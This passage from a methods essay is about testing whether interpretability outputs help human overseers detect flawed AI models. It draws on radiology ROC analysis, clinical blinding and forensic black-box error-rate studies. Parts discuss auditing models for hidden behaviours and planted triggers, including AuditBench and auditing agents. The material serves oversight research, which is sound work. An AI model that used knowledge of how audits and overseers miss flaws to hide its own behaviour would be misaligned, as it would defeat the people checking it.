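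The usual formula for d′ doesn't work with the stricter hit rate. Suppose someone flags half of all models at random and picks one of eight possible reasons at random. Their false-alarm rate is 50%, but they flag a flawed model for the right reason only 6% of the time. The formula would give a d′ of −1.5, which is much worse than chance, even though they were only guessing. One solution is to calculate d′ from the ordinary verdicts and report alongside it the share of hits with a correct reason.

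### Pointing to the flaw

Radiologists can also reach the right verdict by luck, as when a doctor calls a patient back because of a harmless spot in one breast and the tumour is in the other. Localization ROC (LROC) analysis deals with this by giving credit only for a correct location. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (Lin and Gifford, 2026) used it in tests where four volunteers looked for simulated lesions. The volunteers rated their confidence that each image contained a lesion and marked where they thought it was. A mark counted as a hit only if it was close enough to the lesion.

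The LROC curve plots these stricter hits against false alarms at every threshold. For someone who flags at random and has a one-in-eight chance of pointing to the right place, the curve is a straight line that rises only to 12.5%. The area under it is 0.06, compared with 0.5 for guessing on an ordinary ROC curve.

Researchers have to decide how close a participant's mark must be to a flaw to count as correct. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* accepted marks within 2 mm of the centre of a 3 mm lesion, which allowed half a millimetre for an unsteady hand. The tolerance can change the result considerably. In one condition of *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people saw images of dense breasts for a quarter of a second. When they correctly said that cancer was present, they located it correctly only 10.8% of the time. Under a more generous rule, which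 the researchers introduced after the experiment, the figure rose to 20.4%, compared with 9.1% for guessing. People can evidently sense that something is wrong without knowing where it is, but the measured rate of correct locations depends on the tolerance, so researchers should set it in advance.

Scoring location takes more work, but it can reduce the number of cases a study needs to detect a given difference. *The FROC paradigm*, a chapter of an online textbook on radiology, explains that ignoring location reduces statistical power.

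With AI models, a location could be a region of a picture, a passage in a transcript or a row in a table of features. For a bone-age model that relies on a hospital tag, participants could click on the part of the X-ray that they think misled it. Casper and colleagues scored heatmaps in this way without participants, by comparing them with the known positions of pasted triggers. Of 16 methods, only occlusion consistently beat a simple program that marks the edges of objects. Occlusion covers parts of the picture in turn and records how the output changes. Pointing suits flaws tied to one part of a picture but doesn't work for a style or a blur that affects the whole picture.

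### The effect of several guesses

Allowing participants several guesses makes it easier for them to succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditing agent submit ten predictions about a model's hidden behaviour and count the attempt as a success if any is right. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours in AuditBench and picked ten at random would succeed 10/14, or 71%, of the time.

An auditor who doesn't know the list has a much smaller chance of being right with each guess, but extra guesses still raise the overall chance of success. If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A success rate therefore means little without the number of guesses and an estimate of how often guessing alone would succeed. Requiring ten guesses also prevents the auditor from reporting that a model is sound, so every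 sound model would receive ten false accusations.

Real models can have several flaws, so allowing only one answer may be unreasonable. Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis lets people mark as many suspicious places as they like and counts the wrong marks. *Extracolonic Findings* describes a curve that plots the share of real abnormalities located against the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. For AI models, researchers could plot the share of planted flaws found against the number of wrong suspicions per model. An overseer who finds 14 of 20 flaws with one wrong suspicion for every two models would then look much better than one who finds 14 with eight wrong suspicions per model. That difference should count because somebody has to investigate each suspicion.

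A single session can include several of these questions. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* calculated hit rates for whole cases and for individual lesions, a false-alarm rate and the area under the ROC curve using only readers' marks and ratings from 1 to 5. A list of possible flaws reveals what to look for, so participants should rate the model first, then describe and point to any flaw, and see a list only after they can no longer change those answers.

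## What participants and experimenters may know

A list of possible flaws tells participants what to look for, and other facts about a study can also reveal the answer. Researchers prevent this by blinding, which means withholding information that could influence how people behave in an experiment. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) gives the example of a taste test in which people don't know which drink is Coca-Cola and which is Pepsi, what result the researchers expect, the order of the drinks or how many samples they will get. A test of interpretability outputs has similar facts to withhold, from experimenters as well as participants.

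| What to hide | From whom | What goes wrong if it leaks | How a leak shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The kind of flaw** | Participants, session leaders and the people who make the outputs | Participants only have to check for one flaw | Participants name the flaw before they see any output |
| **Which models are flawed** | Participants, session leaders and scorers | Correct verdicts may owe nothing to the output | People do better than chance from file names and layout alone |
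| **How many are flawed** | Participants and session leaders | Participants count their flags and adjust the last few verdicts | Most people flag exactly the true number |
| **The hypothesis** | Participants, session leaders and scorers | People produce the result that the researchers want | The effect appears mainly in people who guess the hypothesis |
| **The condition (real output, placebo or neither)** | Participants where possible, session leaders, scorers and analysts | People try harder with the real output, and scorers and analysts favour it | People guess the condition better than chance |

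### A user study with and without a warning

In their 2022 work on hospital tags and other planted signals, Adebayo and colleagues tested how much it matters whether participants know the kind of flaw. Of the 200 people they recruited, about half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants used the 1-to-5 scale from the researchers' 2020 study to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment. Some classifiers relied on a planted signal and others were sound, as confirmed by the spurious score.

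The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Within each group, people saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, ranked training examples or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Untold group, sound model | Untold group, flawed model | Told group, sound model | Told group, flawed model |
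|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmoothGrad heatmaps** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Ranked training examples** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that an effective method should make people less willing to recommend the flawed model. Participants who weren't told about the flaw gave that model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, with all three methods, so they had doubts but didn't firmly reject it. Participants who were told rejected it only when they had concept scores. The researchers conclude that only concept scores work, and only when people know about the flaw in advance.

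### Caution and discrimination in the ratings

Among participants who were not told about the flaw, those who saw ranked training examples rated both the sound and the flawed model 3, while the control group, who saw only predictions, rated both 4. This suggests that the examples made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3, which is a small difference, but the control group showed none.

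By the same reading, the success of concept scores in the told group is less impressive. Ratings were 3 and 2 in that group, compared with 4 and 3 in the untold group. The gap was one point in both groups, as it would be if the warning had only made people less willing to recommend anything.

The warned control group complicates this because it preferred the flawed model. Its median for the sound model was also a point lower than the unwarned control group's, but its median for the flawed model was still 4. Warned participants who had concept scores or heatmaps did well by comparison. But it's hard to see why a warning would make anyone prefer a flawed model. If that preference was due to chance, chance could also have produced the one-point gaps in the right direction.

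Median ratings can't show how well people distinguish a sound model from a flawed one. Suppose 25 people rate each model. If 13 of them give the sound model a 4 and 12 give it a 3, while 12 give the flawed model a 4 and 13 give it a 3, the medians are 4 and 3, but the area under the ROC curve is 0.52, barely better than guessing. If instead 12 people give the sound model a 5, 12 give the flawed model a 1, and all the other ratings are 3, both medians are 3, but the area is 0.86.

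The study's medians seem to hide some differences. Participants who weren't told about the possible flaw gave the sound model a median rating of 4 both with heatmaps and with only predictions, but a test of the average ratings found a significant difference between the two conditions. Like the tests in the 2020 study, this one looks at a single model at a time, so it doesn't measure how well participants tell flawed models from sound ones. Measuring that would require an ROC curve built from all the ratings. Even then, a deployment rating depends both on whether participants notice a flaw and on how much they mind it.

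### How similar the heatmaps of sound and flawed models look

The comparison with ideal heatmaps showed that sound models' heatmaps can highlight a planted tag about as much as flawed models' do. This may be why the warning didn't widen the gap for heatmaps, since someone who knows to look for the tag will find it in both.

Adebayo and colleagues also defined a false-alarm measure, which compares the two models' heatmaps for the same tagged picture. A high value means that a sound model's heatmap could easily be mistaken for a flawed model's. The measure was 0.64 for SmoothGrad on the dog pictures and ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across four heatmap methods and three tasks. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most clearly on flawed models, so a comparison using only those models would have ranked it first, but it also had the highest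 false-alarm measure on every task.

These figures lack a baseline. Two sound models trained from different random starting points will also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and without knowing how different, we can't say how much of the remaining dissimilarity is due to the flaw.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) raises another objection, that the false-alarm measure couldn't distinguish the best possible explanation from a useless one. The researchers made artificial heatmaps for a simple shape classifier, some ideal, marking a planted stripe only when the model relied on it, and others pure noise. The measure was 0.990 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. However, Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of noise. The two teams evidently calculated similarity differently, so the objection may not apply to the original figures.

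The EDS researchers then trained another classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it was flawed. They trained it on heatmaps from 70 flawed and 70 sound models and tested it on 30 new models of each kind. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even when the picture didn't contain the planted signal and the researchers saw nothing in the heatmap that a person could use. Heatmaps can evidently contain information about a flaw that people can't see. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same flaw, and an overseer who meets a flaw for the first time has no such examples.

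### Searching for a flaw and checking for one

An overseer who knows what kind of flaw to look for can test for it directly. To check whether a bone-age model relies on a hospital tag, she can choose an X-ray with a tag, request a heatmap for the class "before puberty" and look at the corner with the tag. An overseer who has never heard of the problem has to come across a tagged X-ray, look at the heatmap for the right class out of five, and realise that the highlighted corner matters. If one X-ray in 50 has a tag and she inspects ten at random, the chance that at least one of them is tagged is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

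The study's other methods depend on prior knowledge in the same way, because somebody has to pick a tagged X-ray or think of testing the tag as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur.

This may be why explanations look useful in many demonstrations but disappointing in many user studies. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the successes often involved flaws that somebody already knew about or suspected. A researcher who knows about the tag and picks the X-ray, the class and the concept has already done most of the searching. The resulting heatmap may be accurate, but it hasn't been shown to lead anyone to a flaw they didn't know about.

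In practice, people both check models for a specific flaw and search for unknown ones. A hospital that has read about X-ray models relying on the type of scanner can check its own model for that, so a test with told participants is realistic. Untold participants better represent an engineer who has to search a finished model for anything wrong with it. They still know that they are in a study, though, and are probably more alert than they would be if researchers had slipped a flawed model into their ordinary work.

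In one intermediate case, entrants in the 2024 competition run by Casper and colleagues knew that some ordinary object made the classifier output "lawn mower", but not which object. Their high success rate shows how well specialists can search for a trigger when they already know which output it causes.

A study's wording can also point participants to possible flaws, so they only have to check for them rather than find them. Sixt and colleagues asked how relevant each named attribute was to the system, so even participants who had never thought about the background had to consider it. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) described a wolf classifier that relied on snow and stated that the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to one model's list. Participants then marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. This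 design can test whether people can clean up a model they know is suspect, but not whether they would have suspected it without being told.

Telling participants too little makes their mistakes hard to interpret. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers should give participants a chance to understand the artificial world of the experiment. A participant who hasn't been told what counts as a flaw may approve a model that relies on a tag because they missed the tag, or because they didn't realise that relying on it was a flaw. Researchers can define a flaw as reliance on anything unrelated to the child's age, without mentioning tags. They should also say whether a model counts as flawed if it uses good evidence too. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people judging concept-based explanations did not seem to notice when an AI used irrelevant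 features in addition to relevant ones.

### Why researchers can't reuse participants who know the answer

Someone who has learned that one model relied on a hospital tag will look for tags in every later model. Researchers can test a person before and after telling them about such a flaw, but they can't reverse the order, and the person will have had more practice by the second test. Randomly assigning different people to the two conditions avoids both problems. Similarly, it made sense for Casper and colleagues to recruit different people for each method in their 2023 surveys, because all the surveys asked about the same triggers. Anyone who had recognised a fork in one method's images would have expected a fork in the next.

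One person can still judge several models with different flaws, as long as she gets no feedback until the end. Learning about even one flaw would teach her that models take shortcuts, and she might then report flaws more often. Participants can also tell each other what the flaws are, especially if they come from the same department or mailing list. If they do, hit rates for the same flaw will probably rise from the earliest sessions to the latest.

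The people who make the outputs can also know too much. In one part of the 2024 competition, teams produced images to help online workers recognise 12 triggers that the organisers had already published. The workers didn't know the triggers, but the teams did, and could have adjusted their methods until, for example, the images for the fork trigger looked like a fork. They couldn't do that for the four secret triggers, so success on those is better evidence that a method can find something new.

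### Which models are flawed, and how many

Medical trials have long had to hide which patients receive the real treatment, and much of their practice also applies to interpretability studies. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting such trials, warns against giving everyone in a group the same code. If every flawed model's file name starts with "B", a participant who works out that one of these models is flawed can identify the rest. Giving each model its own random code prevents this.

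The guideline also describes a problem with balanced groups. If exactly four of every eight patients receive the treatment, a staff member who discovers this can predict some later assignments. Similarly, a participant who knows that five of her ten models are flawed, and has already flagged five, may pass the rest without looking. Researchers can avoid this by letting the number of flawed models vary at random from person to person, even if they tell everyone the average.

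### Guessing the hypothesis or the condition

Participants who work out what the researchers hope to find may try to help them find it. Psychologists call this problem demand characteristics. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces the concept to Martin Orne, who was struck by how eager people were to be good subjects. In a test of heatmaps, a helpful participant might report more doubts after seeing one because she assumes it is there to reveal something.

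The danger may be small online. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports no sign that revealing the hypothesis to experienced online participants changed their behaviour. Earlier studies had found consistent effects only in small, in-person samples of students who received strong cues. The husky study, which used a small sample of students, is closer to those conditions.

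Researchers can check whether participants guessed the hypothesis by asking them at the end what they thought the study was about. In *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* (2023), ten people in the second experiment guessed correctly, and removing them did not meaningfully change the results. *A fragile effect* goes further and counts the people who both guessed the prediction and behaved as predicted. They made up only 12% of the sample, too few to explain the effect.

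Participants will know whether they have a heatmap, but researchers can hide whether it is real or a placebo. Asking participants afterwards which they had can be misleading, because their guesses may depend on how well they did. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that patients who recover may guess that they received the real treatment because they recovered. Similarly, an overseer who found the flaws easily may conclude that her heatmaps were real. A pilot can avoid this problem by having people try to tell real heatmaps from placebos before they judge any models.

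### Session leaders, scorers and analysts

Session leaders can influence results without meaning to. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which students timed rats in a maze. Students who believed their rats were bred to solve mazes well recorded better performances than those who believed theirs were bred to solve them poorly, though all the rats were ordinary and assigned at random. A session leader who knows which model is flawed might similarly give participants more time with it or react to a wrong answer. Running the session on a computer, or with a leader who doesn't have the answers, prevents this.

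In medicine, the evidence that blinding matters is strongest for the people who judge outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 47 studies of blinding. In 83 trials where blinded and unblinded assessors could be compared within the same trial, the odds ratio, a standard measure of a treatment's effect, was 14% more favourable without blinding. For patients and healthcare providers, the best-adjusted estimate was 6%, and the true figure could be zero.

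In a test of interpretability outputs, the scorer is the equivalent of an assessor and decides, for example, whether "something odd in the corner" counts as finding the hospital tag. A scorer who knows that an answer came from the heatmap group might be more generous. Answers often reveal their group by mentioning the heatmap, so somebody else should remove such references before scoring. Scorers can also match each answer to a list of possible flaws without knowing which flaw, if any, the model had. To check whether the blinding worked, researchers can ask scorers to guess which group each answer came from. The plan for *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))* includes a similar check for its assessors.

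Analysts decide whom to exclude, when to stop collecting data and which comparison to emphasise, and they can more easily make these decisions in favour of a desired result when they know which group is which. Holman and colleagues compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology and found that effects were about 27% larger in those without blinding, although the experiments may have differed in other ways. Exclusions matter particularly when they affect the groups unequally, as they did in Sixt and colleagues' study. A blinded analyst could have decided on those exclusions without knowing which groups they would affect.

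The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, a study of premature babies, describes an unusually strict version of this precaution. Two statisticians analyse the data separately, knowing the groups only as A and B. The researchers then write two abstracts, one for each possible meaning of the labels, before they learn which is correct.

Readers learn little from the word "blinded" alone, because it can apply to many different people in a study. In a survey about 200 medical trials described as "double blind", authors reported 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded, according to the CONSORT guideline. Adebayo and colleagues use "blinded" in another sense, for participants who didn't know about the spurious signals. A published test should therefore state who knew what, and when they learned it.

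## What forensic proficiency testing teaches about error rates

Forensic examiners do much the same job as people who inspect AI models. A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clean one from a suspect and decides whether the same finger left both. A firearms examiner does the same with the fine marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Both judge by eye, without a formula for how much similarity is enough.

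*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014) reports that people once described fingerprint identification as infallible, or as having a "zero error rate" in experienced hands. Casework could hardly correct this belief, because nobody knows for certain who left a crime-scene print, and examiners rarely learn that they were wrong. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which some called false positives impossible and others estimated the rate at one in two for pattern evidence. When asked for a source, 79% couldn't name one.

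An overseer who approves a model with a hidden flaw may never find out either. This section's rules for interpretability studies are drawn by analogy, however, and the forensic error rates themselves don't carry over. Forensic examiners have years of training and compare two objects, while an overseer often inspects one model with an unfamiliar tool.

### How a black-box study works

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that the reliability of a method based on human judgement can be established only by testing how often examiners get the right answer. It called this a black-box test, in which the examiner is the black box and researchers record only the evidence that goes in and the answer that comes out. Three of the seven forensic methods that PCAST reviewed had no such tests.

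A typical study has five steps, as Khan and Carriquiry (2023) explain in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*:

1. Researchers collect pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, and keep a record of which are which.
2. They give the pairs to working examiners without the answers. Each examiner judges many pairs, and several examiners judge each pair.
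3. The examiner decides whether the crime-scene sample is good enough to compare.
4. If it is, the examiner answers "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". Firearms examiners say "elimination" instead of "exclusion".
5. Researchers check the answers. A false positive is an identification of a different-source pair, and a false negative is an exclusion of a same-source pair.

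In signal detection terms, the match is the signal, a false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a miss.

A good study also includes samples with no match. If every cartridge case has a match in the set, examiners can succeed by picking the closest one, as Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*. That strategy would be dangerous in a real case, where the police may have the wrong gun. Similarly, participants who choose a model's flaw from a list should sometimes see a model with none of the listed flaws.

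The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and hadn't said how many studies a method needs. The required number is still in dispute. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) notes that PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison based on two black-box studies, and that only one more has appeared since.

Their more serious complaint is that fingerprint examiners have no standard method, so nobody can credit a low error rate to a particular way of comparing prints. Similarly, if participants in an interpretability study use heatmaps however they like and do well, another team won't know what to copy. Researchers should therefore write down a procedure, for example which inputs to try and what to look for, and check that participants follow it.

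### Error rates for fingerprints and firearms

In 2011, the FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis published the best-known fingerprint study. Each of its 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. To make the pairs from different fingers difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for similar prints.

Examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the different-source pairs, counting only prints they judged good enough to identify someone. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-source pairs. Five examiners made all six false positives, but 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. A follow-up study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), summarises these results.

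Seven months after the first test, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". None repeated a false positive, though the researchers could retest only four false positives. Examiners repeated 68 of 226 false negatives (30%). The researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time, so a second examiner would catch more wrong exclusions than the first examiner would by looking again.

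About one in ten decisions changed even though the prints were the same. By analogy, if people judge a model before and after seeing an interpretability output, some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the output. A comparison group that judges the model twice without seeing the output would show how often this happens.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and many guns made consecutively, which can have similar marks. On average a third of the sets were matches, but the share varied from 20% to 46%, so counting matches wouldn't have helped examiners.

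| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Bullets** | 0.66% | 2.87% |
| **Cartridge cases** | 0.93% | 1.87% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that allows error rates to differ between examiners. About 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, and a similar share made none on cartridge cases. Thirteen people made 54 of the 112 errors. One examiner declared a match for four of 18 different-source bullet sets. The average error rate from such a study is a poor guide to any one examiner's accuracy, and the same may be true of an average hit rate and any one overseer.

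### Three ways to count "inconclusive"

The false-positive rates look very low partly because examiners often declined to decide. These are the answers for bullets, without the few sets that examiners called unsuitable or didn't properly record:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same gun** | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| **Different guns** | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

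When the bullets came from different guns, examiners said so 34% of the time and answered "inconclusive" 65% of the time. The error rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers.

| Inconclusive answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Counted as correct** | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| **Left out** | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| **Counted as errors** | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 329 of 1,405 (23%) |

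The same 2,842 answers can therefore give a false-positive rate of 0.7% or 66%.

Monson and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the gun that could be false. Impact, dirt and corrosion can destroy the marks on a bullet, and an examiner who can't tell whether a gun fired it should say so, since a wrong guess could help convict an innocent person. Laboratory policy also contributes to inconclusive answers, as 7% of the examiners worked under rules that let them avoid eliminating a gun based on its fine marks alone.

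Critics reply that examiners can answer "inconclusive" to avoid a decision even when the evidence is good enough to make one. A study of palm prints gives this some support. Khan and Carriquiry report that when one examiner answered "inconclusive", another reached a decision on the same pair 61% of the time, although that doesn't prove the second examiner was right to decide. Examiners who know they are taking a test also have a reason to be cautious, because nobody will mark "inconclusive" as wrong.

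Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review eight positions in this dispute. They agree that an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but they don't think this makes the error rate an adequate measure. If examiners using some method answered "inconclusive" every time, they would never make an error, but the method would be worthless. Two error rates can't describe a test with three possible answers, so Swofford and colleagues want researchers to publish the full table of counts.

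The full table also shows what an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases and answered "inconclusive" for 35.9% of the different-gun pairs but only 6.5% of the same-gun pairs. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio:

P(inconclusive, given different guns) / P(inconclusive, given the same gun) = 0.359 / 0.065 ≈ 5.5

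An inconclusive answer therefore multiplied the odds that the cartridge cases came from different guns by about 5.5. A jury that treated it as no evidence either way would be unfair to the defendant.

Whether an error rate includes inconclusive answers matters less when people seldom give them. In a study of handwriting, leaving them out raised the false-positive rate only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Kukucka still objected, in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), that including inconclusive answers amounted to counting them as correct. In their *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that they hadn't counted these answers as correct, since each one lowered the share of correct decisions, and that they had also published the rate without them.

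Another option, from signal detection theory, is to treat "inconclusive" as the middle of a three-point rating scale. For the bullets, d′ is about 3.2 if only an identification counts as a "yes", but about 1.5 if "inconclusive" counts as well. A gap this large means the simple model with two equally wide curves doesn't fit the pooled answers.

One likely reason is that examiners need different kinds of evidence for the two decisions. Guyll and colleagues point out that close agreement between marks can justify an identification, but disagreement doesn't justify an elimination in the same way, because wear or debris can make one gun leave different marks on two occasions. Similarly, an overseer may be able to flag an AI model based on one clear sign of a flaw, but ten clean heatmaps wouldn't prove that the model is sound.

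Similarly, an interpretability study can offer an "unsure" option as long as the researchers decide beforehand how to score it and publish the number of "pass", "flag" and "unsure" answers for both flawed and sound models. Suppose that without heatmaps an overseer passes 16 of 20 sound models and flags 4. With heatmaps, she passes 8, flags 1 and is unsure about 11. Her false-alarm rate drops from 20% to 5%, but she also passes half as many sound models. If she rated how likely a flaw is even when she is unsure, the researchers could check whether she can still tell flawed models from sound ones.

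### Missing answers

Some examiners enroll in a study but never answer a question. Khan and Carriquiry examined how missing answers could affect the results of the 2021 palm-print study by Eldridge and colleagues. Of the 328 examiners who enrolled, 226 answered at least one question. Each of these 226 had 22 different-source pairs to judge, for a total of 4,972. They answered only 2,560, counting "inconclusive" as an answer. For the rest, they either didn't respond or judged the print too poor to compare.

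There were 12 false positives, and 12 out of 2,560 is 0.5%. That is a fair estimate for all 4,972 pairs only if examiners would have done equally well on the ones they left out. They may instead have left out the pairs they were most likely to get wrong. In general:

observed error rate = e·w / [e·w + (1 − e)·r]

Here e is the error rate examiners would have if they answered every pair, w is the chance that they answer a pair they would get wrong, and r is the chance that they answer a pair they would get right. If w and r are equal, they cancel and the observed rate is e. If w is smaller than r, the observed rate is lower than e.

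Khan and Carriquiry fitted one model in which w and r had to be equal and one in which they could differ.

| | "Inconclusive" counted as correct | "Inconclusive" counted as missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering doesn't depend on being right** | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| **Answering may depend on being right** | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The higher figures need some scepticism. An error rate of 8.4% across 4,972 pairs would mean about 418 errors, but only 12 appear in the data. Examiners would have to have answered 3% of the pairs they were going to get wrong and 56% of those they were going to get right, which would make them remarkably good at sensing their own mistakes in advance. Khan and Carriquiry expect that more information about the examiners and the prints would lower the estimates. They use the models to show how much the missing answers could matter, and don't claim to have found the true error rate.

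A cruder method bounds the false-positive rate without a model. The rate is 12 in 4,972, or 0.2%, if every missing answer would have been correct, and 49% if every one would have been wrong. The true rate is surely nearer the bottom of this range, but the data alone don't show how near.

Monson and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who left their firearms study early and those who stayed. This is mildly reassuring, but errors were so rare that the comparison could have missed a real difference, and it covers only the sets that examiners judged. Another 83 examiners expressed interest but never took part.

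By analogy, an interpretability study should account for everyone assigned to a condition and report missing verdicts separately for each condition and for flawed and sound models. If 10 of 100 verdicts on flawed models are missing and 63 of the other 90 are flags, the hit rate is 70% among the answers and between 63% and 73% overall, depending on what the missing verdicts would have been. Missing verdicts matter most when the interpretability output causes people to quit, because those who stay may be those who found it easy. Sixt and colleagues excluded some participants, and verdicts lost through such exclusions should also count as missing.

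### Declared and undeclared tests

Examiners know when they are taking a declared test, but an undeclared test looks like an ordinary case. Monson and colleagues ran a declared study, although the staff who dealt with the examiners didn't know the answers.

People may take more care when they know they are being tested. Monson and colleagues reply that people may also take less care, since nobody's freedom depends on a test, and that the examiners in their study worked without the second reviews that catch mistakes in real cases. Monson and colleagues assume that these effects roughly cancel out, but a study can't test that assumption if its examiners know they are being tested. Examiners might also require more or less evidence in a test than at work, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes how little anyone knows about the thresholds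 they use in real cases.

An undeclared test avoids the problem by measuring people during ordinary work. PCAST wanted the FBI Laboratory to make such tests routine, according to *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016). The Houston Forensic Science Center already slips test cases into its examiners' normal workload. These include fingerprint cases, according to *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* (Bécue and Champod, 2022).

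Undeclared tests are hard to arrange on a large scale. Monson and colleagues decided against one because they would have had to send disguised samples to many laboratories and risk mixing them up with real evidence. Research rules also required the examiners' informed consent.

By analogy, a company whose staff inspect models before release could add disguised test models to the queue, some with a planted flaw and some sound. Staff could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they would come. Somebody outside the team would keep a list of the test models and make sure no flawed one reached customers. To test whether an interpretability output helps, the company could decide at random which test models come with it. It would also have to randomize the output for real models, because otherwise a missing output would reveal that a model was a test.

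Test models should be hard to distinguish from the models staff normally examine. Staff would soon have recognized the AuditBench models that finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. Asking staff later which models they suspected would show whether the test had stayed hidden.

Undeclared tests also produce results slowly. If an overseer inspects four models a week and one in 20 is a test, they would see about ten tests a year. So it makes sense to run the main experiment as a declared test and use a few undeclared ones to check whether people do as well in their ordinary work, where flaws may be much rarer and easier to miss.

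### Tests that are too easy

Fingerprint specialists have often complained that the ready-made proficiency tests sold to laboratories are too easy. Bécue and Champod recount how three lawyers, all assistant public defenders, took a commercial fingerprint test and made no false positives. A published reply pointed out that they had a high false-negative rate and might not have worked independently. Anyone can avoid false positives by never declaring a match, so their result doesn't show whether the test was too easy.

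Harder tests produce more errors. When Koehler and Liu gave 135 agencies in China two pairs of very similar prints from different people, the false-positive rates were 15.9% and 28.1%, compared with 0.1% in the FBI study. They chose pairs close to the worst case, but such pairs do turn up. In another study that Bécue and Champod describe, researchers searched for 245 simulated partial prints in a database of almost seven million people, and about 15% of the searches found a close lookalike among the first 100 candidates.

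Kellman and colleagues conclude that a single error rate for fingerprint comparison is too crude, because some comparisons are far easier than others. Difficulty also varies in firearms comparison. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners correctly identified 99.3% of same-gun pairs from HiPoint pistols but 87.4% from Berettas, which usually leave fewer marks. Examiners are also less consistent when comparisons are difficult. In the fingerprint retest by Ulery and colleagues, they repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or moderate but only 69% of those they had rated difficult.

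Similarly, a high score in an interpretability study means little until we know how hard the models were to judge. One check is to pilot the test on people with no training and no interpretability output. If they catch nearly as many flaws as the study's participants, with no more false alarms, the test is too easy. The researchers can then use the pilot results to sort the models into easier and harder groups and report hit and false-alarm rates for each. Sound models that look suspicious would be the equivalent of lookalike prints.

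Separate rates for easy and hard flaws also let readers adjust the result to their own work. Suppose overseers miss 5% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones. They would miss 7% of all flaws in a test where nine out of ten are easy, but 15% at a company where half are hard.

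## How the rarity of flaws changes the results

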